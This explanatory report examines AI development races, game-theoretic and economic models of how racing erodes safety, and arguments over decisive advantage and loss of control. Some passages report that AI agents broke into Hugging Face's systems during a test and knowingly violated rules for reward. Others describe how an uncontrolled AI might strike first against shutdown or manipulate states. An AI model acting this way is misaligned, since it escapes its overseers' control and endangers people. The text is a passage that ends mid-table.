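# Technological races and superintelligent AI: does the risk of extinction call for a different approach?

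## Technological races, ordinary risk management and superintelligent AI

In a technological race, companies or states compete to develop a technology first, or to keep a better version of it than their rivals have. Battleships, jet airliners and computer chips all developed in this way. The competitors usually dealt with dangers as they appeared. When an aircraft crashed, for example, engineers found out why and made the next design safer. A race to develop artificial intelligence (AI) is now under way, and several of the companies in it are trying to build systems more capable than any person. Some of their chief executives have warned that such systems could escape human control and cause human extinction, leaving nobody to repair the damage.

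### Races with and without a finishing line

Some technological races end once someone wins. When two laboratories look for the same drug, patent law gives one of them the exclusive right to sell it, normally for twenty years from the date of filing, so the other has little reason to continue. The United States and the Soviet Union raced to put people on the Moon, and American astronauts landed first, in July 1969. The last American crew left in December 1972, and nobody landed there in the following fifty years, largely because the race had already been won.

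An open-ended race has no agreed finishing point, so a competitor can lose any lead and has to keep renewing it. Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought* in 1906 with ten 12-inch guns, which made every older battleship second-rate, including Britain's own. Germany began to build similar ships. New British battleships carried 13.5-inch guns by 1912 and 15-inch guns by 1915. Chipmakers have been in such a race for decades, since a manufacturer that shrinks its transistors first can expect others to match it within a few years.

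In such a race, competitors care more about gaining the next small lead than about where the race is heading. A lead attracts customers and investors, whose money funds the next round, while a company that falls behind has less to spend on catching up. A company that slows down is immediately worse off, but the benefits of greater care come later and are shared with its rivals. Before selling shares to the public in November 2026, Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, warned investors in its prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" (quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*).

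Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has warned of the same pressure. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that a commercially driven "race to the bottom" can make the risks of AI more acute. His remedy is a "race to the top", in which a careful company shows that safer practice is possible and its rivals copy it to win staff and customers. But a company pulls its rivals along more strongly when it leads, and, as Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, concedes, being ahead also speeds up the whole field. So even a developer that would like everyone to slow down has a motive to stay in front. (Some strategists think that superintelligent AI would turn out to be a finishing line after all, because its first owner could overrule everyone else.)

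### Superintelligence, alignment and loss of control

An AI model on its own answers questions or summarises documents. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) describes an AI agent as a model inside software that breaks a large project into smaller tasks and has the model work through them. Superintelligent agentic AI would far exceed people at nearly all cognitive tasks and pursue goals through its own actions. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, stop or direct the system. It could happen even if alignment succeeds. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, wrote in November 2026 that even with perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control", according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond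 our control’*.

*The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, a survey by Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, two of whom work for the campaign group ControlAI, sets out the argument that loss of control could end in extinction. Developers may build a superintelligent system before they know how to align it. Almost any goal the system then pursues will require energy and computing hardware, and it will plan better than the people who try to stop it. Eventually it takes resources that people need to live, and by then nobody can switch it off or change its goals. Control might also pass to AI systems gradually, as governments and companies hand over more decisions to keep up with their rivals. Other experts reject this argument. They expect AI to replace people in many tasks but to leave states and economies recognisable, and they do not expect extinction. The estimates of the risk that Amadori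 and colleagues take from a Wikipedia list range from 0% (Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks) to over 95% (Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the danger). These are personal judgements that are not based on any record of accidents, and they do not all measure the same thing. Dario Amodei's estimate of 10–25%, for example, includes deliberate misuse. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) found that most of those who fear such an outcome think it is more likely to be a few years away than a few months.

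In AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, compared the companies' pursuit of superintelligence to Russian roulette. Amodei objects to treating the risk as a dice roll with fixed odds. He thinks the danger depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can inspect it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. If he is right, developers can improve the odds, but racing can worsen them by leaving less time for these precautions.

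### How an industry ordinarily manages risk

Ordinary risk management means weighing expected losses against benefits, learning from accidents, and repairing or compensating the damage. Aviation is a familiar example. In January and April 1954, two de Havilland Comets, the first jet airliners in service, broke up over the Mediterranean, killing everyone on board. Britain grounded the Comet. Engineers at Farnborough put a Comet fuselage in a water tank and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure inside it to simulate flights, until the metal cracked from fatigue. De Havilland then redesigned the aircraft. Boeing also benefited from the findings before its own jet airliner entered service in 1958.

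The industry has since made this routine. Investigators recover the flight recorders and publish the probable cause, regulators turn some of the recommendations into rules, and airlines and their insurers pay the families. A flight is worthwhile as long as its benefit *b* is greater than *p* × *L*, where *p* is the probability of an accident and *L* is the resulting loss. Over millions of flights, the average loss per flight comes close to *p* × *L*, so insurers can price it, and every good investigation lowers *p* a little.

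Ordinary risk management works only if somebody survives the accident to investigate it and to receive compensation. It also requires repeated trials, because without them the estimate of *p* is a guess and no later flight can benefit from the lesson. Finally, the loss must be bounded so that benefits elsewhere can outweigh it.

Suppose a technology carries a 1% chance of disaster every year, so that about one disaster is expected per century. If the disaster is a crash, the industry learns from it and the rate falls. If the disaster would kill everyone, the chance of surviving the century is 0.99^100, or about 37%. Nobody would be left to learn from such a disaster, so any lessons have to come from near misses and smaller failures, which help only if they resemble the large one.

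People survive much of what currently goes wrong with AI and can learn from it, roughly as airlines learn from accidents. In July 2026, during a test, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the working time that its researchers recorded on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September, and the growth picked up markedly after that incident.

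Aviation regulators also try to prevent crashes by certifying aircraft before they carry passengers. Amodei wants a similar system for AI, modelled on the US Federal Aviation Administration. Under his plan, as summarised in *Dario Amodei Proposes Sweeping AI Policy Framework Across Five Fronts* (2026), outside testers would examine the most powerful models for dangers including loss of control, and the government could block an unsafe release. The comparison is helpful but limited, because aircraft examiners know what to look for largely from earlier crashes, and there are no earlier failures of superintelligence to study.

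### Two games

Game theory can explain why competitors might race even when all of them would prefer not to. A combination of choices is an equilibrium if no competitor can gain by changing its own choice alone, even if the outcome is not good for anyone.

Two developers, A and B, can each hold back or race. In the tables below, the first number in each cell is the outcome's value to A and the second is its value to B. The numbers are invented, and only their order affects the equilibria. The first game is the prisoner's dilemma.

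| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. Racing is better for A either way, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both held back. Trust does not help, because A would do better by racing even if it were certain that B would hold back.

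If mutual restraint is worth more to each developer than racing alone, and the outcomes otherwise keep the same order, the game becomes a coordination game, also called a stag hunt.

| Coordination game | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

This game has two equilibria, one in which both developers hold back and one in which both race, because in each case neither gains by changing its choice alone. A's best choice depends on the probability *q* that it assigns to B holding back. On average, holding back is worth 4*q* + 1(1 − *q*) to A and racing is worth 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), so A does better by holding back when *q* is above one half. With these numbers, two developers that both want restraint will still race if each thinks the other will probably race, and a reliable way of checking on a rival could be enough to change the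 result.

Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is also easier to sustain when the same competitors play repeatedly. Suppose each developer holds back until the other races, and from then on always races. A developer that breaks the truce gains 1 in the current round (4 instead of 3) and loses 1 in every later round (2 instead of 3). With no known last round, the truce holds if each side values the next round at least half as much as the present one. This requires that each side can see what the other is doing and that there is a next round. Even if the race is open-ended, a decisive lead or extinction could end it.

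A deadly enough technology does not necessarily turn the first game into the second. If racing alone endangers the racer too, its value might drop from 4 to below 3, and holding back becomes the best reply to a rival that holds back. But the danger lowers other payoffs too. A developer that holds back while its rival builds a lethal system dies along with the rival, so it may gain very little from its restraint.

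### The race in December 2026

The leading developers are close together. On 30 November 2026, Amodei wrote that American companies at the frontier are "rarely more than a few months apart", The Business Times reported. For that reason, he called a six-week delay in his own company's training plans very substantial. Six weeks would be half of a three-month lead. Test scores are also close. On 19 November, the blogger Zvi noted in *AI #195* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests. Anthropic had released its model ten days earlier.

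AI capability is also rising quickly, though the rate depends on what one measures. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures capability with a "time horizon". Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an AI agent's 50% time horizon as the time a human expert needs for tasks that the agent is expected to complete half the time. In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated that the horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. At the faster rate, it would grow about seventeenfold in a year. That rate depends on the choice of tasks, since METR's previous set gave a doubling time of 109 days for the same period.

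In November METR published the results of an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that the company's test scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) and attributed most of the acceleration to AI itself. Outsiders cannot check this properly because, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

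AI progress looks slower in everyday research than on benchmarks. OpenAI estimates that its agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. That is a fast rise, but METR's January table had already put the 50% horizon of an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, at more than five hours. The tasks differ, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but the gap is consistent with Naam's argument in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks and the forecasts built on them greatly overstate what AI can do in messy real work. METR's own staff found similar weaknesses when they asked models to design new tests of AI and judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

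Superintelligence may be near or still some way off, but the companies trying to build it are close enough to one another that a few weeks matter to them. Does the possibility of extinction change how these companies and their governments should weigh the risks, or is it just a very large loss to include in the usual calculation? And can anyone steer the companies towards an outcome that benefits people broadly when each expects to lose by slowing down alone?

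## Arguments over what the winner would gain

How much a developer loses by slowing down depends on what the winner would gain. In an open-ended race, the leader stays ahead for a few months or years before its rivals catch up, and few people would risk extinction for that. But many who favour racing think the first state or company to build superintelligence would gain a decisive advantage, meaning a lead large enough to overrule or disarm every rival. The race would then have a finishing line, and whoever came second could permanently lose their independence.

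### How a small lead could become decisive

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out this possibility in *Superintelligence* (2014). He modeled the growth rate of a system's intelligence as the effort put into improving it divided by the difficulty of improving it further. People supply the effort at first, but he expected the system itself to supply most of it eventually. Each improvement would then add to the effort behind the next, and growth would speed up unless the difficulty rose just as fast. If the transition to superintelligence took days or weeks, the leader would probably finish before anyone else had begun, while a transition lasting decades would probably involve several projects at once.

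Suppose an AI does all the research, and its first doubling in ability takes 12 months. Each doubling also doubles the research effort. If every doubling requires one and a half times as much work as the one before, the second takes 9 months, the third takes 6.75, and all the doublings together take no more than 48 months. If every doubling requires three times as much work, the second takes 18 months and the third 27, so progress slows even though the research is fully automated.

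*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) uses the term "intelligence explosion" only for the first pattern, in which capability would reach infinity in a finite time. A real system would run into physical limits before that. Nobody knows which pattern AI will follow. Researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) disagreed about whether such an explosion is possible. Toby Ord analyses the most extreme kinds of growth in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), but he accepts that self-improving AI might bring important gains that fall well short of them.

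If a rival follows the first path three months behind, the leader is less than 20% ahead early on. By the leader's eleventh doubling, after about 46 months, it is roughly nine times as capable as the rival, although the delay is still three months. On the second path, a three-month lead matters less and less over time. Amadori and colleagues describe a "dominance doctrine" whose supporters expect any gap to keep growing once AI does the research. For the gap to keep growing in relative terms, capability must grow faster than steady doubling, which would keep the ratio between leader and rival constant.

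In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, used this reasoning to argue for an American race against China. In "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he draws on the Gulf War of 1991. A US-led coalition whose military technology was 20 to 30 years ahead beat one of the world's largest armies in a 100-hour ground war, losing 31 tanks and destroying more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner expected superintelligence to produce a century of military progress in less than a decade, so that a lead of one to three years could be just as decisive. He thought such a lead would work even against a nuclear power, because better sensors would find submarines, tiny drones would sabotage launchers, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for every missile.

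If military technology advances ten times as fast as usual, a three-month lead equals two and a half years of ordinary progress, far less than the coalition's lead over Iraq. At a hundred times the usual pace, it equals 25 years. A lead of a few months is therefore decisive in Aschenbrenner's sense only if AI speeds up weapons development enormously and factories can produce the new weapons as fast as they are designed. The comparison is also limited because Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and a country that has them can still destroy a city with 25-year-old missiles.

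The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo worked with a similar range of speeds. By a soft takeoff he meant something like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) answered the objection that gradual progress would keep rivals close together. A few months later he realised that one of his key arguments was "importantly flawed". *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* restated the original argument more carefully, explained the flaw and revised his overall view.

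### How rivals catch up

The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, question whether any single step would be decisive. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as capable as the most competent people in every cognitive field.) They imagine AI progress as a series of numbered levels. A state with a level-30 system might dominate a rival at level 15, but not one at level 29. The leader would therefore need a large lead, and its rivals have several ways to catch up. They can train their own models on the answers of the leader's model, which developers call distillation. They can also steal the model itself. AI companies generally reach level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale, and only level 5 would keep out the best-equipped state attackers. As a last resort, a rival can sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres.

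Aschenbrenner agreed about theft. He thought China could easily infiltrate American laboratories, so he wanted them to tighten their security. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that AI may eventually help defenders more than thieves, and that a leader's AI might keep finding better algorithms faster than others can copy them. Their objection therefore makes a decisive advantage less likely but doesn't rule it out.

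The argument over nuclear deterrence is also unresolved. The political scientist James Fearon thinks that nuclear states could take countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) report his view in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, but doubt that anyone can judge. They compare people speculating about this to gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them. Their doubt weakens confident claims on both sides, including Aschenbrenner's claim about drones.

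Followers currently catch up quickly. According to Amodei, the leading American companies are only a few months apart, and models that anyone can download have sometimes been close behind. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which came close to OpenAI's o1 on tests of mathematics and programming, four months after OpenAI first showed o1 to the public. At METR's doubling time of 89 days, a three-month gap equals about one doubling in the length of tasks that AI agents can complete.

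Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, notes that some version of the feedback loop in which AI helps to build AI already operates, though researchers have not agreed on how to measure it. OpenAI caught up with Anthropic in November despite the AI-driven speed-up that METR estimated at Anthropic. The loop may still be weak, or OpenAI may have a similar one.

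But these lags describe models that companies have released, and they may not last. If a leader kept its best model for its own research, rivals could not copy the model's answers and outsiders would not see how far ahead the leader was. Even a reliable figure of three months could not rule out a decisive lead, since the delay in the example above stays at three months throughout. The lag would be more worrying if the leader's doubling time kept shrinking while its followers' delay in months did not.

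### Inventing a technology and putting it to use

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding thinks this attention to the frontier is misplaced. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that countries have gained most from broadly useful technologies by spreading them through the whole economy. Germany led the world in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, but the United States pulled ahead economically, which Ding attributes largely to the many American factories and engineers using machine tools and standardised parts. Ding and Allan Dafoe have applied this reasoning to war and, according to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, think it rather unlikely that a state could quickly turn advances in AI into military dominance. A military also needs large numbers of drones and other weapons, which better software does not build by itself.

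Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reach a similar conclusion in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to take decades to transform the economy, because organisations must change how they work before they benefit much from it. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with one big electric motor. The large gains came decades later, once they rearranged their factories around small motors on each machine.

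If using a technology matters more than inventing it, coming second can be an advantage, as it was for Boeing after the Comet crashes. A second mover in AI could copy what works at lower cost and learn from what goes wrong. It would lose that advantage if the first mover's mistake killed everyone, or if the first mover could forbid others to build their own.

The best reply to Ding, Narayanan and Kapoor is that superintelligence could do much of the spreading itself. An AI agent might redesign a factory, which electric motors could not do, and a company can copy software far faster than it can train engineers. Aschenbrenner suggested that the first few superintelligent systems might be enough to defeat a rival before anyone had deployed them widely, for example by hacking into its military and shutting it down. This reply is stronger for computer networks than for mines, power stations and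 shipyards, which take time to build however good the plans are.

### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept the main assumptions behind racing: the first superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, states understand this, and states care above all about survival. On those assumptions, they argue, a state would still have to get past war, loss of control and concentrated power before it could benefit from winning.

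The first risk is war, because a rival would see the project as a threat to its existence and might attack data centres or chip factories while it still could. Katzke and Futerman write that the United States could expect to avoid this only if its nuclear-armed rivals did not grasp what was at stake, did not know how far the project had advanced, or thought they could win themselves. In the first case, there would be no race to win. In the second, the project would have to stay secret, which would be very difficult given its staff, supply chains and electricity use. In the third, the race would be too close to leave any time for safety. Espionage makes the dilemma worse, because it would wipe out the lead if it succeeded and give the rival government more reason to attack if it failed. Young (2025), in *Who's Driving?*, also warns that the struggle for control could end in catastrophe before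 anyone has built AGI.

However, Rendall and colleagues see reasons to doubt that a state would go to war over a computer program. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and neither China nor the United States would lightly attack another nuclear power over something that looked harmless. Rendall and colleagues think a government might still accept the risk, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if its rival's AI were visibly improving at an explosive rate.

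The second barrier is loss of control. A system able to defeat every army would be the worst system to lose control of. It would also have to improve extremely fast to get that far ahead of other AI systems, leaving little time to develop new safeguards. Aschenbrenner drew the opposite conclusion from the same danger. He argued that with a two-year lead the United States could stop for six months to work on alignment, but with a two-month lead it would have no time to spare.

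Probably the best argument for racing is that the leader could use its lead to work on safety, but a state must race to build up that lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before the next one replaces it. Amodei concedes that the leader also speeds up the whole field, which adds to the problem. The extra lead has to give researchers more time than the race took away, and the leader must be willing to use it.

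Even a state that kept control of its AI would have to worry about who held that control. The company, project leader or security agency in charge could overrule its own government as easily as a foreign one. Amadori and colleagues mention a possible "snap coup", perhaps by an engineer who had hidden a back door in the system. Aschenbrenner feared a permanent Chinese dictatorship more, and he hoped that American constitutional checks would hold. Katzke and Futerman share his preference for democracy but object that a race would require speed and secrecy, which would weaken those checks just when the country needed them.

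Both papers express their conclusions as games. The first three columns of numbers below show how Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum revise the prisoner's dilemma, and the last shows the coordination game that Katzke and Futerman propose. The numbers are illustrative.

| Outcome for one state | Case for racing | With greater risks | With a smaller prize | Katzke and Futerman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 | 10 |
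| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| It holds back alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude from the revised numbers that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But racing and restraint are only tied, at 3 each, if the rival holds back. If the rival races, racing yields 1 and restraint yields 0, so a state never does worse by racing. Their case depends on the further claims that a state which races makes its rival more likely to race and that cooperation brings benefits of its own.

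Restraint is easier to justify in Katzke and Futerman's game. With *q* again as the probability that the rival holds back, restraint is worth 10*q* and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), so restraint is better whenever *q* is above one ninth. They add that even a mild preference for mutual restraint would preserve their analysis. The type of game would stay the same, but each state would need to be far more confident that its rival would hold back. If mutual restraint were worth 2.1 instead of 10, *q* would have to be above about 0.91.

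### Why an agent differs from a weapon

A nuclear bomb does nothing until someone uses it, and deterrence works because the people who might use it know that the other side can retaliate. The bomb's owner may fear theft or accident but need not fear that the bomb will act on its own. Superintelligent agentic AI could act without waiting for an order, and Katzke and Futerman observe that much of its military value would come from that ability.

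The first state to build a superintelligent AI may not be the one that wins, because it would keep a decisive advantage only as long as it controlled the AI. Rendall and colleagues suggest that an AI that escaped control could itself take the dominant position the competitors were racing for. Threatening its owner would then be useless, because the owner would no longer control it. People could threaten to shut the AI down, but this might give it a reason to strike first. It could also play states off against one another. Rendall and colleagues cite the researcher Lukas Gloor's suggestion that an AI might send copies of its code to weak governments and promise to help them dominate the world.

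Those who expect the winner to dominate reply that its engineers will solve the control problem in time. The AI would then be more like an army that never disobeys, and the winner would still gain dominance. Current evidence does not settle whether the engineers will succeed. Rendall and colleagues cite the investigations of the break-in at Hugging Face as evidence that AI systems knowingly violate rules in pursuit of the reward they were trained to seek. Such systems have already acted against their developers' wishes, but they are far less capable than a superintelligent AI would be, and alignment methods may improve or fail as capability rises.

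### What strategic argument can settle without data

Although nobody has observed a superintelligence, the claims made for racing can still be checked for consistency with one another. If superintelligence would arrive suddenly and defeat nuclear powers, rivals have a strong motive to attack the project developing it, and losing control of it would be catastrophic for its owner too. If the advantage would be gradual or temporary, a state can survive coming second. It may still want better AI for its economy and armed forces, which Katzke and Futerman distinguish from a race to superintelligence. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, published by the research institute RAND, warn that expecting an overwhelming and lasting first-mover advantage could itself drive a dangerous all-out race. They recommend that the United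 States prepare to withstand whatever course AI takes.

Racing can still be rational, as one of Katzke and Futerman's own examples shows. In it, the United States believes it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and that there is a 20% chance China will build one if it holds back. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it builds if both figures are fixed. An agreement that cut the chance of a Chinese superintelligence to 5% would make restraint the better choice. A large enough risk of war, which the example leaves out, might do the same. The percentages are invented, and no one can work out real ones from strategic reasoning alone.

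## Mathematical models of how racing reduces safety

In Katzke and Futerman's example, the chance of losing control is fixed at 10%. But developers partly determine this risk by deciding how much care to give up for speed, and each developer's decision depends on what it expects its rivals to do. Game theorists and economists have modeled this choice by making assumptions about what the competitors want and know, then working out how much safety each would choose and how likely a disaster would be.

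### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out a model that several later ones build on. In this model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, whatever safety levels the other teams chose.

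A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. At *e* = 0, a team does not care who wins. At *e* = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, which is an extreme view if the disaster is extinction. μ measures how much skill matters compared with skipping precautions. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score, which often decides the race if μ is 1.5 but rarely does if μ is 10. The model does not address whether greater danger deters racers.

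Armstrong and colleagues think AI research resembles a race in which teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals', because organisations know what resources they have but not how hard the problem is. If two such teams compete with μ = 1.5 and *e* = 1, both choose the same *s*, and each wins half the time. If one of them lowers its safety by a small ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* − (1 − *e*)*s*, or *es*, so the team gains ε*es*/μ. It also becomes more likely to cause a disaster in the half of cases it would have won anyway, so it loses ε/2. Neither team wants to change when the gain equals the loss, which happens at *s* = μ/(2*e*). This is 0.75 here, so the chance of disaster is 25%.

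If each team knows only its own capability, a weak team takes more risk and a strong one can be more careful. In equilibrium, a team chooses a safety level of *s* = *c*/(1 + *e*), up to a maximum of 1. In this example, *s* = *c*/2. The more capable team wins. Its capability averages 1, so its safety level averages 0.5 and the chance of disaster rises to 50%.

If both teams know both capabilities, only the gap between them matters. The leader chooses a safety level equal to the gap divided by *e*, again up to 1. Suppose the capabilities are 1.2 and 0.9, and *e* is 1. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, which gives it a score of 0.9 and leaves a 70% chance of disaster. The other team could match that score only by dropping every precaution and making a disaster certain. If *e* were 0.5, the leader could raise its safety level to 0.6. The other team could still win by cutting its own safety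 level to just under 0.3, but it would then get slightly less than the 0.3 (half of 0.6) it gets by letting the leader win.

The table below applies the formulas to two and five teams, averaging over all possible capabilities, with μ still at 1.5.

| Chance of disaster | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows any capability | 25% | 0% | 70% | 40% |
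| Each team knows its own | 50% | 33% | 75% | 58% |
| Everyone knows all of them | 52% | 30% | 75% | 54% |

Lower enmity reduces the risk throughout the table, and the risk is lowest when teams know no one's capabilities, including their own. Once teams know their own capabilities, also learning their rivals' slightly raises the risk between two teams with high enmity and slightly lowers it between two with lower enmity. More teams mean more risk in every row, but this doesn't always hold. If μ is 5, *e* is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability, the risk is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five. In that case only weak teams skimp on safety, and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

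### Which racer takes the risk

The race in this model happens once, and whoever is ahead by any margin wins. A draft of *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) instead models a race between two states over many periods. In each period, a state can use its current technology or wait until it understands the technology better. A state with complete understanding can use the technology without risk, but pushing it to the limit before then may cause a disaster that harms both states.

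A laggard waits if its technology is so poor that it has little chance of winning even by being reckless, or if it would not much mind losing. A laggard that hates to lose and has technology just good enough to win is dangerous because it gambles, and the leader may take more risk in response, to finish before its rival causes a disaster. In this situation the overall risk falls if the laggard catches up, because it can then get the same performance from a technology it understands better. In the other two cases the risk rises when the laggard catches up. Stafford and colleagues do not conclude that other countries should help or hinder a laggard. They think reducing enmity may be more effective, because greater enmity never lowers the risk in their model and often raises it.

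They also found that safer technology can lead to more disasters. In one of their examples, where *e* is 0.3 and one state is ahead, neither state uses its technology to the full if each attempt carries more than about a 20% chance of disaster. Below about 17%, both use it to the full at every stage. If engineers cut the risk of each attempt from 21% to 16%, the race as a whole becomes more dangerous. Further improvements reduce the overall risk, since the states are already taking as much risk as they can.

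### When it helps to know a rival's progress

Armstrong and colleagues' finding about information depends on their assumption that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) relaxed this assumption in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. In their model, a state with a higher score is more likely, but not certain, to win, and a number *m* measures how decisive a lead is. If one state's score is 0.3 higher than its rival's, its chance of winning is 57% when *m* is 1, 86% when *m* is 6 and 99.8% when *m* is 20. As *m* grows without limit, the model approaches Armstrong and colleagues' model.

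More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because each precaution that a state drops improves its chances by more. Learning about each other can make states more or less careful. If they discover that they are far apart, both have less reason to take risks, since the laggard is unlikely to catch up and the leader is under less pressure. If they are close, both drop precautions. This second effect is stronger in highly decisive races, so secrecy is safer there, while openness is safer in less decisive ones. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, where enmity is high (0.9), the switch comes at *m* = 6.

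Nobody has measured *m* for AI. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), an earlier draft, suggests that *m* would be high if progress came mainly from adding computing power to known methods, and low if researchers still had to find the right algorithm. Test scores currently show that the leading companies are close together, which is dangerous for them to know if progress does come mainly from computing power.

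Emery-Xu and colleagues also dropped the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser can cause one too, the race becomes more dangerous, because each state takes the whole slowdown from its own precautions, which provide only part of the total safety. This version is probably closer to AI development, where a company that comes second still has a powerful model that could escape its control.

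### Three labs and a common rule

In the November paper *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, describes a race between AI companies with specific dates and percentages. Gan follows three labs through a "takeoff period" that starts with an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to use for making its models more capable. It puts 5% into safety research and uses the rest to serve customers.

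The hazard is the chance per month that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Part of it comes from using a powerful model, and part from training a stronger one with unknown properties. Safety research reduces both parts, and its benefits accumulate. A lab that slows down therefore spends longer at each level of danger but reaches each level knowing more about safety. Under Gan's assumptions, one year of safety research removes about 64% of the hazard at every later level, so delay is usually worthwhile.

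When the three labs race, each uses 50% of its computing power for capability research. They finish the takeoff in 18 months, and the probability of catastrophe is 75%. If a common rule set the same research share for all three, at the level best for them jointly, that share would fall to 0.06%. The takeoff would then last 69 months, and the probability of catastrophe would fall to 5.8%.

The 75% is an assumption taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan does not present it as an estimate. The 18 months and the number of labs come from the same example, whose figures are judgements.

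The 69-month figure also depends heavily on what Gan leaves out. The labs care only about what they own at the end of the takeoff, not about revenue from customers along the way. Gan also excludes the benefits other people would get from earlier AI and their losses in a catastrophe. Under the common rule, the only reason to hurry is a discount rate of 3% a year, so the labs agree to almost stop. If the rule could delay them by no more than 12 months, the takeoff would last 30 months and the probability of catastrophe would be 47%.

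### The prize and the ignored danger

Gan identifies two reasons why labs race faster than they would under a common rule. The first is that they compete for a commercial prize. The second is that a catastrophe caused by one lab destroys all three, but each lab counts only its own third of the damage.

Suppose one of three evenly matched labs is considering another month of delay. A month's head start raises a lab's chance of winning the prize from 33.3% to 35.0%. Because the prize is worth three times what each lab keeps whether or not it wins, this raises the lab's expected payoff by about 2.5%. Arriving a month earlier is worth another 0.25% because of discounting, so the lab gives up 2.75% by waiting. It counts only a third of the harm that waiting prevents, so it waits only if the full benefit is at least three times as large, or 8.25%. Under a common rule, no lab loses ground to another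 and all the harm counts, so a benefit of 0.25% is enough.

This benefit is the fall in cumulative hazard, which is the sum of the monthly hazards. The benefit shrinks as the labs slow down, and they stop slowing when it falls to the level they require. The table shows the results of removing one or both of Gan's reasons for racing. The 37-month figure follows from Gan's formula for arrival dates.

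| Reasons for racing | Benefit required for a month's delay | Capability research | Takeoff | Catastrophe probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
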